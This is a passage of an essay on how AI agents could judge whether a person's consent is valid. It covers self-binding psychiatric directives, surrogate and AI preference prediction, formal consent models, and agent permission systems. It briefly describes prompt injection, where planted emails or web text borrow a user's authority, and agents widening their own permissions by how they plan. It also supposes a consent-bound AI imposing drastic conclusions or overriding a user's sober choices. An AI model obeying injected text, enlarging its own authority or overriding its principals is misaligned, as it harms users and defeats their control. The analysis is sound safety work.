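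In Sweeney's scheme, whether the killing is at level 1 or level 0 depends on that document. The earlier consent has to remove a duty not to kill, so doubt about whether that consent still applies should count against acting. The woman's movements may have been reflexes, but an AI system should not treat an old permission as stronger than a present sign of resistance when the act can't be undone.

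### Ulysses contracts

Some people want that resistance overridden. In a *Ulysses contract*, or self-binding directive, a person asks doctors to treat her during a future episode of mental illness even if she then refuses. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that she wants to go into hospital if she has hardly slept for three nights and starts giving away money, whatever she says at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and to ignore him when he begs for release.

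Patients seem to like self-binding directives. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published a survey of British people with bipolar disorder, in which 82 percent of the 565 who explained their views on the directives were in favour. Most of these supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Respondents had chosen to answer a survey about their illness, so people who distrust psychiatry may have been under-represented.

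There is less evidence about the effects of such agreements. Trials have mostly tested crisis planning, in which a patient records her wishes for a future episode but doesn't necessarily bind herself to anything.

| Trial | What patients received | Compulsory admission or treatment, with and without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, England, 2004 | A crisis plan agreed with staff | 13% and 27% |
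| Thornicroft and colleagues, England, 2013 | The same kind of plan | 18% and 20%, not a significant difference |
| Tinland and colleagues, France, 2022 | A directive written with help from a trained peer | 27% and 40% |

The larger English trial may have failed because many clinicians took little part in the planning. The French result is encouraging, but it shows that planning can prevent compulsion, whereas a Ulysses contract authorises it. A patient who trusts her plan may go to hospital willingly, and then nobody has to enforce the plan.

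The contract also seems to require more than consent can provide. People can normally withdraw consent at any time, and even a promise to accept treatment wouldn't obviously entitle doctors to use force. If the patient still has capacity when she refuses, doctors should respect her refusal, even if her earlier self would have strongly objected. If she has lost capacity, they can often treat her in her best interests without any contract. The contract is then useful mainly as a record of what those interests are, which hospital and drugs she prefers, and which early signs to look for.

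That leaves the days when a manic episode has begun but she can still pass a test of capacity, which are the days for which people most want to bind themselves. A contract can't settle whether she has capacity, but the signs she listed are good evidence, since she knows the course of her illness better than an assessor who has just met her. A similar instruction to an AI assistant, such as to hold large transfers for 48 hours when she seems unwell, does less harm if it proves mistaken, because she loses only two days and can still object before anything becomes final.

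### How well relatives guess

Most patients who can't answer have left no instructions, so someone else decides. In the United States, at least 70 percent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5 percent of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

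In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict what patients want. The studies used imaginary illnesses because an unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in a given scenario, and each surrogate separately tried to predict the patient's answers. The review covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, who gave 19,526 paired responses.

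Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did better in scenarios involving the patient's current health (79 percent) than in those involving dementia (58 percent), where patients are most likely to need a surrogate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71 percent in scenarios of cognitive impairment, but individual results ranged from 33 to 100 percent.

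These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients wanted treatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about an imaginary stroke. The surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want an emergency clot-dissolving drug 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing yes for every patient would have been slightly more accurate.

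Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. Here *o* is 0.96 and *e* is about 0.951, so κ is only 0.18. When the question was whether the patient would join a particular kind of research trial, κ was −0.02, no better than chance. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which fits some decisions but not all.

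The evidence is mixed on whether earlier discussion helps surrogates predict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant benefit from it, or from letting patients choose their own surrogate. *I Wish I Knew*, which examines what older people know about their partners' wishes, cites work suggesting that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But a 1994 study in the later review linked discussion to clearly better predictions. Surrogates' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In research on African-American dialysis patients cited by *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, only 35 percent of surrogates shared the patient's goals for end-of-life care, and their confidence had little to do with whether they did.

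### Predicting preferences with AI

If families are often wrong, a statistical model might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and the treatments they would want, then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose.

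Critics object that a patient's age and religion are not her reasons for making choices. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to this objection by proposing a version called the P4. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a language model on material about the individual patient, such as her writing and past medical choices. Doctors could then consult the model as a kind of psychological copy of her.

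Tests are still at an early stage. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first proof of concept for a machine-learning predictor, comparing several techniques on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor is population-based, so the study doesn't show whether a P4 would work. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) reports that language models in earlier work predicted *average* choices with about 70 percent accuracy, but that it was unclear whether they could predict an individual's. It tested this by giving GPT-4 synthetic patients, generated from real people's answers about accepting a kidney transplant. Because a statistical model determines the synthetic patients' preferences, even a perfect score wouldn't show that GPT-4 can predict those of real patients.

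*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no predictor has entered clinical practice in the 18 years since the first proposal, and attributes this to designs that don't fit how clinicians decide. A University of Washington project was at the conceptual stage when *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* described it. Its researcher hoped for an accuracy of about two-thirds, roughly what surrogates already achieve.

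A single accuracy figure can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want a life-saving treatment. Treating everyone is right 80 percent of the time. A predictor that identifies 10 of the 20 who would refuse, but wrongly classes 8 of the willing as refusing, is right 82 percent of the time. Following it spares ten people treatment they didn't want but lets eight die who wanted to live. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

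Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a model trained on a whole population can misrepresent the values of minorities. It points out that Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, in part because of both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A predictor can't easily tell these reasons apart, so it might mistake a patient's distrust of doctors for a wish to receive every possible treatment.

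A P4 would rely less on group averages, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that it faces a dilemma. A patient's messages can illustrate this. If she wrote to a friend that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, her family can read the message and don't need a model. If she wrote only about football and her grandchildren, it is hard to see how a model could infer her view of ventilators without relying on what similar people want. Defenders could reply that many patients fall between these cases, and that their hundreds of small remarks about pain, dependence and hope together indicate what they would want, though no relative has time to collect them. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a test against the stated choices of real people. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proposers answer all the published criticisms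 they knew of. They concede that some have merit but deny that these are reasons not to develop a P4.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported using a tool that predicts the patient's preferences, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

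Wendler has suggested a compromise, the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck reports. Doctors would tell the family what the tool predicts, for instance that the patient wouldn't want dialysis, and follow the prediction unless the family had reason to think otherwise. A daughter who had discussed dialysis with her father could overrule the tool, while one who didn't know what he wanted would carry less of the burden of choosing. But this makes the prediction a default, and a grieving daughter may accept it for reasons unrelated to her father's wishes. It would be safer to ask her what she thinks he would want, and why, before showing her the prediction.

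Patients without relatives could gain the most from a tool that predicts treatment preferences, because the doctors who decide for them usually know nothing about their values. But they also have nobody to notice when a prediction is wrong. For them, a predicted refusal of life-saving treatment should count for less than a card in their purse refusing it, since the card at least records something the patient decided.

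## How an AI system could apply the definition

A card in a patient's purse is much stronger evidence of what she wants than a predicted refusal. An AI system that acts for people constantly has to weigh mixed evidence like this. It has to choose whether to act, ask or wait without being certain that anyone's permission is valid.

Suppose that at two in the morning, a man tells the AI agent that manages his money to send all his savings to the partner who left him on Monday. He adds that he has finished a bottle of whisky. The money is his, the instruction is explicit, and nothing suggests that anyone is threatening him. Under Sweeney's definition, his permission is probably invalid because he is probably not in his right mind. But the definition includes no rule for what the agent should do when it is unsure whether someone is in his right mind.

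### Formal models of consent

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that a person who communicates something makes three kinds of claim at once.

- *Objectively*, consent is a public act. Other people must be able to observe it, and nobody may coerce the person who gives it.
- *Subjectively*, consent is something a person means to do. She must be mentally fit, intend to consent and pay attention, and her beliefs must be true and include the relevant facts.
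- *Practically*, consent has to fit its social setting. Rules such as a minimum age must allow it, and the recipient must neither dominate nor mislead her.

Singh proposes judging these criteria from the viewpoints of the giver, the receiver and a third party, who may see different things. The man with the whisky knows whether he means what he wrote, but he may not realise how drunk he is. His agent can read the message and compare it with years of transactions, but it can't see whether someone is standing behind him. His bank, as a third party, can check whether a court has frozen the account or whether the company that runs the agent earns a fee on the transfer. Singh gives no rule for settling disagreements among the three.

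Sweeney's definition omits attention and power. Attention matters because a sane, sober and well-informed user may still click "approve" without looking. Requiring true and complete beliefs is too strict, for the same reason that requiring full understanding was too strict for patients. Singh's list is a research plan rather than a procedure. He points out that most writing on consent is about judging afterwards, as a court does, whether someone did wrong, while an agent has to decide before it acts.

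Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, developed something closer to a procedure. They define consent as an action that removes the consequences of breaking a norm that protects someone's control over what is theirs. They write each instance of consent as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩, where *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of terms they agree on, *g* is the goal that *R* has stated, and *t* is the action. The terms include an authorisation, with conditions for when it starts and expires, and normally a commitment by *R* to achieve the stated goal once it has acted.

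The main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that allegedly broke an Illinois law by storing biometric data from users' photos without their consent. In the model, a user authorises Facebook to scan her photo in order to suggest a tag. The authorisation starts when she uploads the photo and expires if she deletes her account. Storing biometric data is a different action, so the general prohibition on it still applies. The model therefore represents the scope of consent, which Sweeney leaves out.

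An instance of consent begins with the status "negotiating". It becomes "active" if the two sides agree on terms and "deferred" if they don't. Active consent ends as "honoured" if *R* keeps all the terms, "violated" if *R* breaks one, "unrealised" if it expires unused, or "renegotiate" if either side withdraws. Four short algorithms identify whose consent *R* needs, request it, combine those two steps, and update the record.

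An agent using this model would send the man's savings. He owns the money and has authorised the transfer, so his consent is active. The model doesn't test whether someone is drunk, threatened or missing facts, so an agreement made at gunpoint would become active like any other. Apeiron and colleagues claim that the model can identify deception, and it can when a receiver breaks the agreed terms. But the model also allows a receiver to state a goal other than its real one, and records only the stated one.

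The commitment is also a problem because it requires the receiver to promise a result. If Facebook scans a photo and then suggests no tag, it has violated the consent. Likewise, the neighbour who borrows a bicycle to buy bread violates the owner's consent if the shop has run out. The model also assumes that each resource has a single owner, which rules out joint accounts. Apeiron and colleagues have not yet tried the model in a working system or with users.

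| | Sweeney | Singh | Apeiron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, start and expiry | No | No | Yes |
| Pressure | Threats of force | Coercion and domination | No |
| Missing facts | If someone withholds them on purpose | Yes | No |
| State of mind | Yes | Yes, including attention | No |
| Degrees of doubt about consent | No | No | No |

The two formal models complement each other, since one records the terms of consent and the other lists what makes it valid. An agent could combine them with the earlier conditions as follows:

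1. Find everyone whose claims the act would infringe. If the savings are in a joint account, the other holder has to agree too.
2. Look for a refusal or a withdrawal. If there is one, stop, unless stopping is itself dangerous and there is reason to doubt the person's capacity.
3. Look for a sign of consent that covers this act, for this purpose, at this time.
4. If the person can't give any sign, see whether the emergency exception applies, and don't record the result as consent.
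5. Otherwise, estimate how likely it is that the consent is free, informed and given with capacity.
6. Compare the remaining doubt with what is at stake.

The order matters because a strong result at a later step can't make up for failing either of the first two. For example, the man can't give away the other account holder's share, even if he is sober.

### The transfer at two in the morning

The last two steps need numbers. Those below are invented to illustrate the method.

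| Condition | Probability | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| He meant to send the money | 0.98 | Someone else might have his phone |
| Nobody is threatening him | 0.95 | The request is unusual |
| He knows the relevant facts | 0.90 | He may not realise that the bank can't reverse the transfer |
| He is in his right mind | 0.40 | Whisky, grief and the hour |

If the conditions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 0.34.

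Whether 0.34 is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the permission is valid, *W* the harm from acting when it isn't, and *D* the harm from delaying when it is. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from acting and *pD* from waiting. So the agent should act only when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Losing his savings would be terrible for the man, while waiting until lunchtime would probably be a nuisance. If *W* is 100 and *D* is 5, the threshold is about 0.95 and the agent should wait. If he asks for a taxi home instead, ordering it wrongly would do him little harm, but being stranded drunk at two in the morning could be dangerous. If *W* is 1 and *D* is 5, the threshold is about 0.17, so the agent should order the taxi even if his permission is no more likely to be valid than before. This applies the modest version of the sliding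 scale for capacity to all the conditions together.

Under the formula, with *p* at 0.34 and *W* at 100, the agent should send the money only if the harm from delay would exceed about 198, roughly twice the harm of sending it wrongly. A story about a sick partner who needs surgery tonight might justify that figure, but a fraudster would also tell that kind of story.

Suppose the agent waits, and at noon the man, now sober, repeats the instruction. If the probability that he is in his right mind rises to 0.97, the product of the four probabilities is still only 0.81. It would be only 0.84 even if the agent were certain he was in his right mind. To pass a threshold of 0.95, the four probabilities would need to average nearly 0.99. An agent can rarely be that sure about anyone, so the rule, applied mechanically, would stop most people from ever giving away their savings.

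The agent has to update its estimates of harm as well as its probabilities. A second refusal does more harm than the first, because it starts to take control of the man's money away from him. If *D* rises from 5 to 25, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the agent may send the money. Alternatively, the bank could hold the transfer for a day in case he cancels. If that lowers *W* from 100 to 20 while *D* stays at 5, the threshold is again 0.80.

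### When the conditions depend on each other

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and often they aren't. Whisky makes it harder for the man both to think clearly and to take in a warning about the transfer, so if he is sober enough to be in his right mind, he has very likely understood the warning too. In the extreme case where being in his right mind guarantees that he is informed, the probability that both conditions hold is 0.40 rather than 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, and the overall probability rises from 0.34 to 0.37.

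Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. A man who suddenly asks to give away everything he has might not be thinking straight, or someone might be forcing him. When he repeats the request sober at noon, the first explanation becomes less likely, so the second becomes more likely. If the probability that nobody is threatening him falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the product drops from 0.81 to 0.73, below the revised threshold. A system that treats his sobriety only as evidence of consent will therefore miss some victims of coercion.

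The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities. The agent would estimate how likely it is that he meant the instruction, then how likely it is that nobody is threatening him given that he meant it, and so on. If it can't estimate these, it can still find limits on the probability that all four conditions hold. That probability can't be higher than the smallest of the four individual probabilities, which is 0.40, or lower than their sum minus 3, which is 0.23. Every value in that range is below 0.95 and above 0.17, so the agent should keep the savings and order the taxi however the conditions are related.

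How the conditions are related matters more in ordinary cases. If each of the four has a probability of 0.98, the probability that all of them hold is between 0.92 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent can't tell from these numbers whether it may act, so it should ask another question or find a way to make the act reversible.

A bigger problem is that an agent has little basis for its probabilities. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 70 percent of the days when she predicted a 70 percent chance, but nobody keeps a comparable record of whether people were in their right mind. A developer could check whether users repeated their instructions the next day or later regretted them, but a person can regret a valid decision and be content with one that someone tricked him into. Until there is a better test, giving probabilities to two decimal places overstates what an agent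 knows. The calculation is more useful for showing which doubt to investigate first, and in the man's case that is plainly his state of mind.

Sweeney's lexical levels also cause a problem for the formula. If wrongly acting is a level 1 breach and delay is only a level 0 breach, no finite delay can outweigh it. The threshold then becomes 1, and a surgical robot could never operate because no patient's consent is certain. Sweeney partly avoids this by applying the levels strictly only to breaches that are "sure things". He lets people weigh benefits against the risk of a level 1 breach, as drivers do every day. But he has not yet specified how much benefit justifies how much risk, or when a risk becomes a sure thing.

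### Sweeney's rights equation

The threshold needs a value for *W*. In a later post, which he revised in December 2024, Sweeney proposed formulas for the weight of violating people's rights. For the right to life the weight is

1,000,000(1 − *hc*) / (1 + 9,999*h*)

where *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and *c* is their share of culpability for being there. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1.

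| Person the AI might kill | *h* | *c* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone whom others could endanger only with difficulty | 0.001 | 0.5 | about 90,900 |
| Someone already in danger through no fault of their own | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Someone about to kill through extreme negligence | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 3 |
| Someone about to commit a planned murder | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |
| Someone attempting suicide | 1 | 1 | 0 |

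The trolley problem illustrates these figures. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person. Under the first row, an AI could sacrifice a bystander who is well out of danger only if more than about 90,900 others would die otherwise. Under the second row, it could sacrifice a blameless person already in the trolley's path to save 101 people. Sweeney chose the numbers to match his own intuitions and expects to refine them.

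Sweeney's formula for property has the same form but starts at 10,000 and multiplies the result by the value of what the person loses. With *h* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.5, wrongly taking the man's savings would weigh about 909 times their value. Neither formula has a variable for permission. If permission is valid, there is no violation to weigh; otherwise, the full weight applies. A system unsure whether permission is valid could multiply the weight by 1 − *p*, which would fit the threshold well. The system would still need a value for *D*. Sweeney counts an AI's refusal of its owner's request as a property violation, but he has not explained how to value a refused request.

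The zero for a person attempting suicide is deliberate and leaves that person's life with no protection. Sweeney keeps a murderer's *c* slightly below 1, which gives the murderer's life a little protection, so that if someone has to die, the AI will "sacrifice" the person who is trying to die before anyone who wants to live.

This doesn't fit the right-mind condition. Someone attempting suicide is very often in the extreme distress that Sweeney's glossary describes, and may have been in it for only an hour. If they said "kill me", the definition would treat the permission as invalid, and killing them would be a full violation of their right to life. The equation gives them less protection, although they may have said nothing to anyone. It also treats them as wholly culpable for the danger they are in, while the glossary implies that they may not be thinking clearly.

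Even a valid wish to die would not justify the zero. A person who has decided to end her own life has not agreed to let an AI kill her today to save a stranger, which differs in act, agent, purpose and time. She might agree if asked, and her consent would then take the place of culpability in the equation.

A partial fix would count people as culpable only to the extent that they are in their right mind. If someone attempting suicide has a 0.4 probability of being in their right mind, *c* would be 0.4 and their weight would be 60, instead of the 100 given to a blameless person in the same danger. This is still hard to defend, because it treats wanting to die as a kind of fault. It would be simpler to remove suicide from the culpability scale and treat it as a question of consent. Sweeney's list already requires the AI to help someone attempting suicide survive, so it should not regard their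 life as free to take.

### Considered values or consent

The anonymous critic of Sweeney's first post doubted that an AI needed such a list. The critic argued that if an AI could follow dozens of rules written in ordinary language, it could also follow one instruction to act on the values that people would endorse after long reflection. Working out what that instruction implies is the same kind of task as predicting the consequences of an action, which Sweeney's calculator already has to do.

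Sweeney replied that the first AGIs may have to protect people from badly behaved rivals before they can do anything so ambitious. No human has yet extracted a coherent set of values from humanity, but ordinary people can recognise lying and stealing. He imagined a fairly weak AI that would check a stronger one's plans. If a user asked the stronger AI to make lots of money, the weaker one would reject any plan that involved theft.

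The critic answered that many entries on the list are far too complex for a weak checker. The checker would have to trace a plan's effects across the world to find out whether it fails to spare distant strangers major emotional pain. The same objection applies to permission, because a simple program can detect that money is leaving an account but not whether the owner is in his right mind. Sweeney's reply therefore works for obvious thefts but fails when consent determines whether something is theft.

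The critic's own rule has a different weakness, which is that it lets the AI's predictions about a man's values override his sober decisions. The rule might work well at two in the morning, since he would probably be glad, on reflection, to have kept his savings. But suppose that a month later he is sober and decides to give half of them to his sister, and the AI predicts that after long reflection he would have preferred a pension. Under the critic's rule, the AI would refuse to make the gift, or even buy the pension, and he would lose control of his money.

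The critic could say that most people, on reflection, want to be asked, so the AI would ask. That is a good reply, but the AI would then respect consent only while it predicted that people valued being asked. If it wrongly predicted that they didn't, it would also lose its best way to discover its other mistakes.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, also suggested in a 2019 post, *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, that a system could cooperate with people by seeking their consent, instead of working out what would be best for them and bringing it about. Such a system can understand people poorly without doing much damage. If it wrongly believes that a man wants a pension, it proposes one and he says no, whereas a system that maximises its estimate of his values buys the pension.

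Seeking consent can also create risks. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that an AI bound by moral rules might pose distinctive risks, including when the rules come from theories based on what people could agree to. Nobody consents to being born, and every life contains some harm, so an AI that gave great weight to harm without consent might conclude that people should stop having children. If a powerful system acted on that conclusion, the result would be catastrophic.

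The danger is much smaller if consent limits only what the AI itself does. A rule against acting on people without their permission does not permit a system to stop anyone from having a child. The rule becomes dangerous when the system also has the goal of reducing how often anyone acts without consent. Sweeney's calculator has a little of that goal, because his list includes failing to stop someone who violates another person's rights "right in front of you".

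A limit of this kind can also stop a system from acting at all, because nearly everything an agent does affects someone slightly. If it books the last seat on a train, it can't ask everyone who might have wanted the seat. The first step in the procedure is therefore to look for people with a *claim*. Other travellers may be disappointed, but they have no claim because nobody owed them the seat.

### How AI agents get permission now

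Software engineers deal with a narrower version of this problem, which they call access control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines four terms. An agent's *authority* is the range of resources it may use and effects it may produce. A *permission* allows one specific operation. A *grant* passes part of a user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, and an *approval* is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step or a wider grant.

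Users rarely write out what they permit an agent to do. They state a goal, such as "Write a report from these records and send it to Ms Lee", and the agent chooses the steps. It could process the records on the user's own computer or send them to an outside service, as Nadia's assistant did with her letter. Both methods produce the report, but permission for one need not cover the other. Zhou and Zhang conclude that finishing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority.

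Developers have tried several ways to fill the gap between a goal and a grant:

- They write explicit rules. A system called AgentSpec checks rules whenever particular events occur. These are predictable, but someone has to foresee the event.
- They derive limits from the task. Conseca works them out from information that its designers have marked as trustworthy, and MiniScope selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs.
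- They learn from the user's earlier choices which requests he would allow.

If an agent writes the plan from which its permissions are derived, it can widen its own authority by planning badly. For example, if it plans to use someone's medical records, it will appear to need access to them, even if the task could be done without them. The user or the employer therefore has to set some limit before planning begins.

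An AI agent can also mistake information for permission. While the man with the whisky sleeps, his agent might find an email from his former partner that reads "He promised me the money, please send it." The email may be accurate, but she can't give permission on his behalf. Attackers exploit agents that make this mistake by hiding instructions in web pages and documents, a technique called prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe it as a way for untrusted text to borrow a user's authority.

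Drawing on 89 primary sources, Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. They recommend checking an agent's authority each time it uses a tool, instead of once when it starts work. An agent might still empty an account through fifty transfers that are each small enough to pass. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems.

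### Predicting what users would allow

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software can predict users' permission choices. They had about 200 Americans imagine training a personal assistant, for example to book travel or manage taxes. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

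The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model, which was given some of a participant's earlier choices, with data on people who had chosen similarly. It predicted choices with 85.1 percent accuracy. When it decided only the requests it could predict with high confidence and left the others undecided, its accuracy was 94.4 percent. With no history of the user's choices, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, and one to four earlier queries improved this considerably.

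An agent that made 40 data requests a day with 85 percent accuracy would get about six wrong. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret by itself because people said yes so often, as with relatives' guesses about patients. On average, participants chose "always share" for 34 percent of requests and "never share" for 11 percent. They were most cautious about finance, where the figures were 22 and 17 percent, and most relaxed about entertainment, where they were 56 and 3 percent.

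The choices may be poor evidence of what people want. When participants mistakenly thought the task needed the requested data, they shared it 78 percent of the time. Only about 19 percent of participants made appropriate choices for at least 90 percent of the data. A predictor that learns from these choices will reproduce the mistakes in them, and it could still appear very accurate.

According to Renzo, even a correct prediction cannot replace ideal consent. But a user can consent to the *use* of predictions. If he tells his agent that, when it books travel, it may share any data it predicts with high confidence he would share, he has given a standing permission, and the predictor only estimates what that permission covers. He needs to be able to see what the agent shared and to withdraw the permission. Wu and colleagues studied only access to data. A similar standing permission to give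 away savings would need much tighter limits.

### Why people approve nearly everything

Instead of predicting consent, an AI system could ask every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 percent of the prompts.

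Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a harmful command. Anthropic also reported that, in testing, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time, while its automatic checker caught 89 percent. If people approve 97 percent of safe commands and 86.4 percent of disguised dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only about 1.12. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different settings, but it suggests that clicking "approve" is very weak evidence of informed consent.

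In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for several of its subscription plans. It reported serious unintended harm in 2.4 percent of sessions that used the checker and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. These are the company's own figures, and it benefits if its agent can work longer without interruption. People may also use the two modes for different kinds of work.

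The automatic checker may well make users safer, but it doesn't replace their consent. A programmer who knowingly turns it on has given broad permission and accepted a particular safeguard. One who never noticed the change of default has agreed to less, since silence is weak evidence of agreement unless people know what it means. Either way, the checker would be most useful if it prompted users only about the few steps that matter, because people are more likely to read one prompt a day than a hundred.

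A person also needs more than a confirmation prompt to control an agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and repairing problems. A single instruction can start a long chain of smaller actions, and the user may see only the final result. If the man's agent closes his savings account before asking "Proceed?", his answer gives him very little control.

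### Authorised scope

AI companies have begun to write rules about how far an instruction extends. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, has included a section on "scope of autonomy" since September 2025. Under that section, a model should act within a scope agreed with the user or developer, which covers, for example, the smaller goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check in. An agreed scope of this kind resembles the terms in the model by Apeiron and colleagues, and would separate permission to look after the man's savings from permission to give them away.

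Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people they work for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The second condition relies on a hypothetical refusal, which, unlike hypothetical consent, can only hold the system back. If the system wrongly predicts a refusal, it will usually just ask an unnecessary question. The people a model works for may also allow something that wrongs a third party, such as reading a flatmate's letters. This rule doesn't prevent that, but the constitution deals with harm to others separately.

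A model can correctly identify the limits of its permission and still exceed them, so written rules don't ensure compliance, even with a better definition of consent. Developers therefore also need controls outside the model. If a bank's software blocks the release of the man's savings until noon, the delay doesn't depend on his agent's judgement.
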